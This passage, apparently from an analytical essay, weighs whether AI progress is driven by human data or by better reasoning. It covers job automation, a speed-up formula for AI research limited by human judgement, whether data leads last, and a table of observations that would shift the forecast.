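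Forethought thinks that collecting data about jobs could eventually be quick. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would record about 300 years of experience. Skills specific to one post would take longer, because a model would have to observe the only person doing it. Forethought guesses that, in competitive industries, AI would learn to automate most work within a year of a software intelligence explosion. That guess assumes a model that learns from examples at least as efficiently as people do, which current models don't.

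### AI research that depends on judgement

OpenAI says it has reached its goal of building an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, people at the company still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

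How much this judgement holds back research depends on how much of the work it takes up. If judgement takes a share j of researchers' time and AI makes everything else s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (j + (1 − j) / s)

If judgement takes 20% of research time and AI makes the rest ten times faster, research as a whole speeds up 3.6 times. Even if the rest took no time, the speed-up could not exceed five times. If better reasoning drives progress, models would soon take over much of the judgement as well, and this limit would disappear. If human data drives progress, the limit would last until companies had collected enough examples of good research decisions.

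The recent doubling of Anthropic's pace doesn't show which is happening. If judgement is 20% of the work and entirely human, AI would only need to make the rest 2.7 times faster to double the overall speed. Mowshowitz emphasises that the evaluators observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, and says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without people, less than a year away. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A bottleneck in judgement also might not show until the rest of the work is much faster.

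AI companies have an advantage in automating AI research. As Forethought notes, they have full access to their own research, so they can see where a model goes wrong and build training tasks to fix it. They can also record what their researchers do. Examples of good research taste may be scarce on the web, but AI companies employ many of the people who have it. If the data account is right, the shortage of human data might therefore delay automated AI research less than it delays automation in fields where AI companies have no staff.

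### Whether a lead in data lasts

If human input drives progress, a company with better expert answers, rubrics and user conversations should stay ahead for a while, and its lead might even grow. One reader of Toner's essay argued that better models produce better thinking traces, which help to train better graders, which can set harder tasks. But rivals can hire experts through the same suppliers and learn a good deal by training on the leader's published answers. They can't easily copy the leader's record of how millions of people reacted to its models.

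If better reasoning drives progress, buying human data gives a developer less of an advantage. A rival whose model reasons equally well and needs only a few hundred examples per field can catch up cheaply. Computing power and training methods would then matter more.

Better reasoning can't reproduce data that exist only inside ordinary businesses, such as a manufacturer's private maintenance records. Forethought notes that many firms now refuse to let AI companies train on such data because they fear helping their competitors. It expects some firms to sell at a very high price, perhaps for shares in the AI company. Others could have a model trained for their exclusive use to keep their advantage. Either deal could fail if the firm doesn't trust the AI company or if the firm's employees resist being replaced. In a competitive industry, though, a firm that refuses may struggle once a rival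 has agreed.

### Observations that should change a forecast

A single new model should rarely change a forecast much. If the invented company's human input doubles only once in the next year, the data account predicts a gain of 5 points and the reasoning account predicts 10. Suppose the stories improve by 9 points, on a test whose results typically vary by about 3. That result is 2.3 times as likely under the reasoning account as under the data account, so a forecaster who had considered the two equally likely should now give the reasoning account a probability of about 70%.

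These observations would be informative over the next two years:

| Observation | Direction |
|---|---|
| Spending on human data levels off, but expert readers find that stories and advice keep improving at the old pace through two generations of models | Towards the reasoning account |
| Time horizons keep doubling every few months, but stories and advice stop improving | Towards the data account, or the mixed case with human input as the scarcer input |
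| A company repeatedly doubles RLVR with human data fixed, and publishes the effect on open-ended work | Towards the reasoning account if quality rises each time, and towards the data account if it rises only once |
| Models improve as fast in small fields where nobody buys data as they do in law and finance | Towards the reasoning account |
| Models need far fewer expert examples to reach a given standard in a new field | Towards Toner's view that better reasoning makes human input more valuable |
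| METR's researchers begin to find AI-designed evaluations useful | Towards earlier automation of AI research, but towards the reasoning account only if the models had no training on designing evaluations |
| OpenAI has its automated researcher by March 2028, but people still choose which ideas to pursue | Towards judgement as a lasting bottleneck |
| Models already write better than the best experts, and readers still prefer each new one to the last | Against a lasting limit at the level of human experts |
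| A rival that buys much less human data matches the leader at open-ended work | Against a lasting lead from proprietary data |
| A new algorithm learns unfamiliar jobs from about as few examples as a person needs | Towards faster progress on either account |
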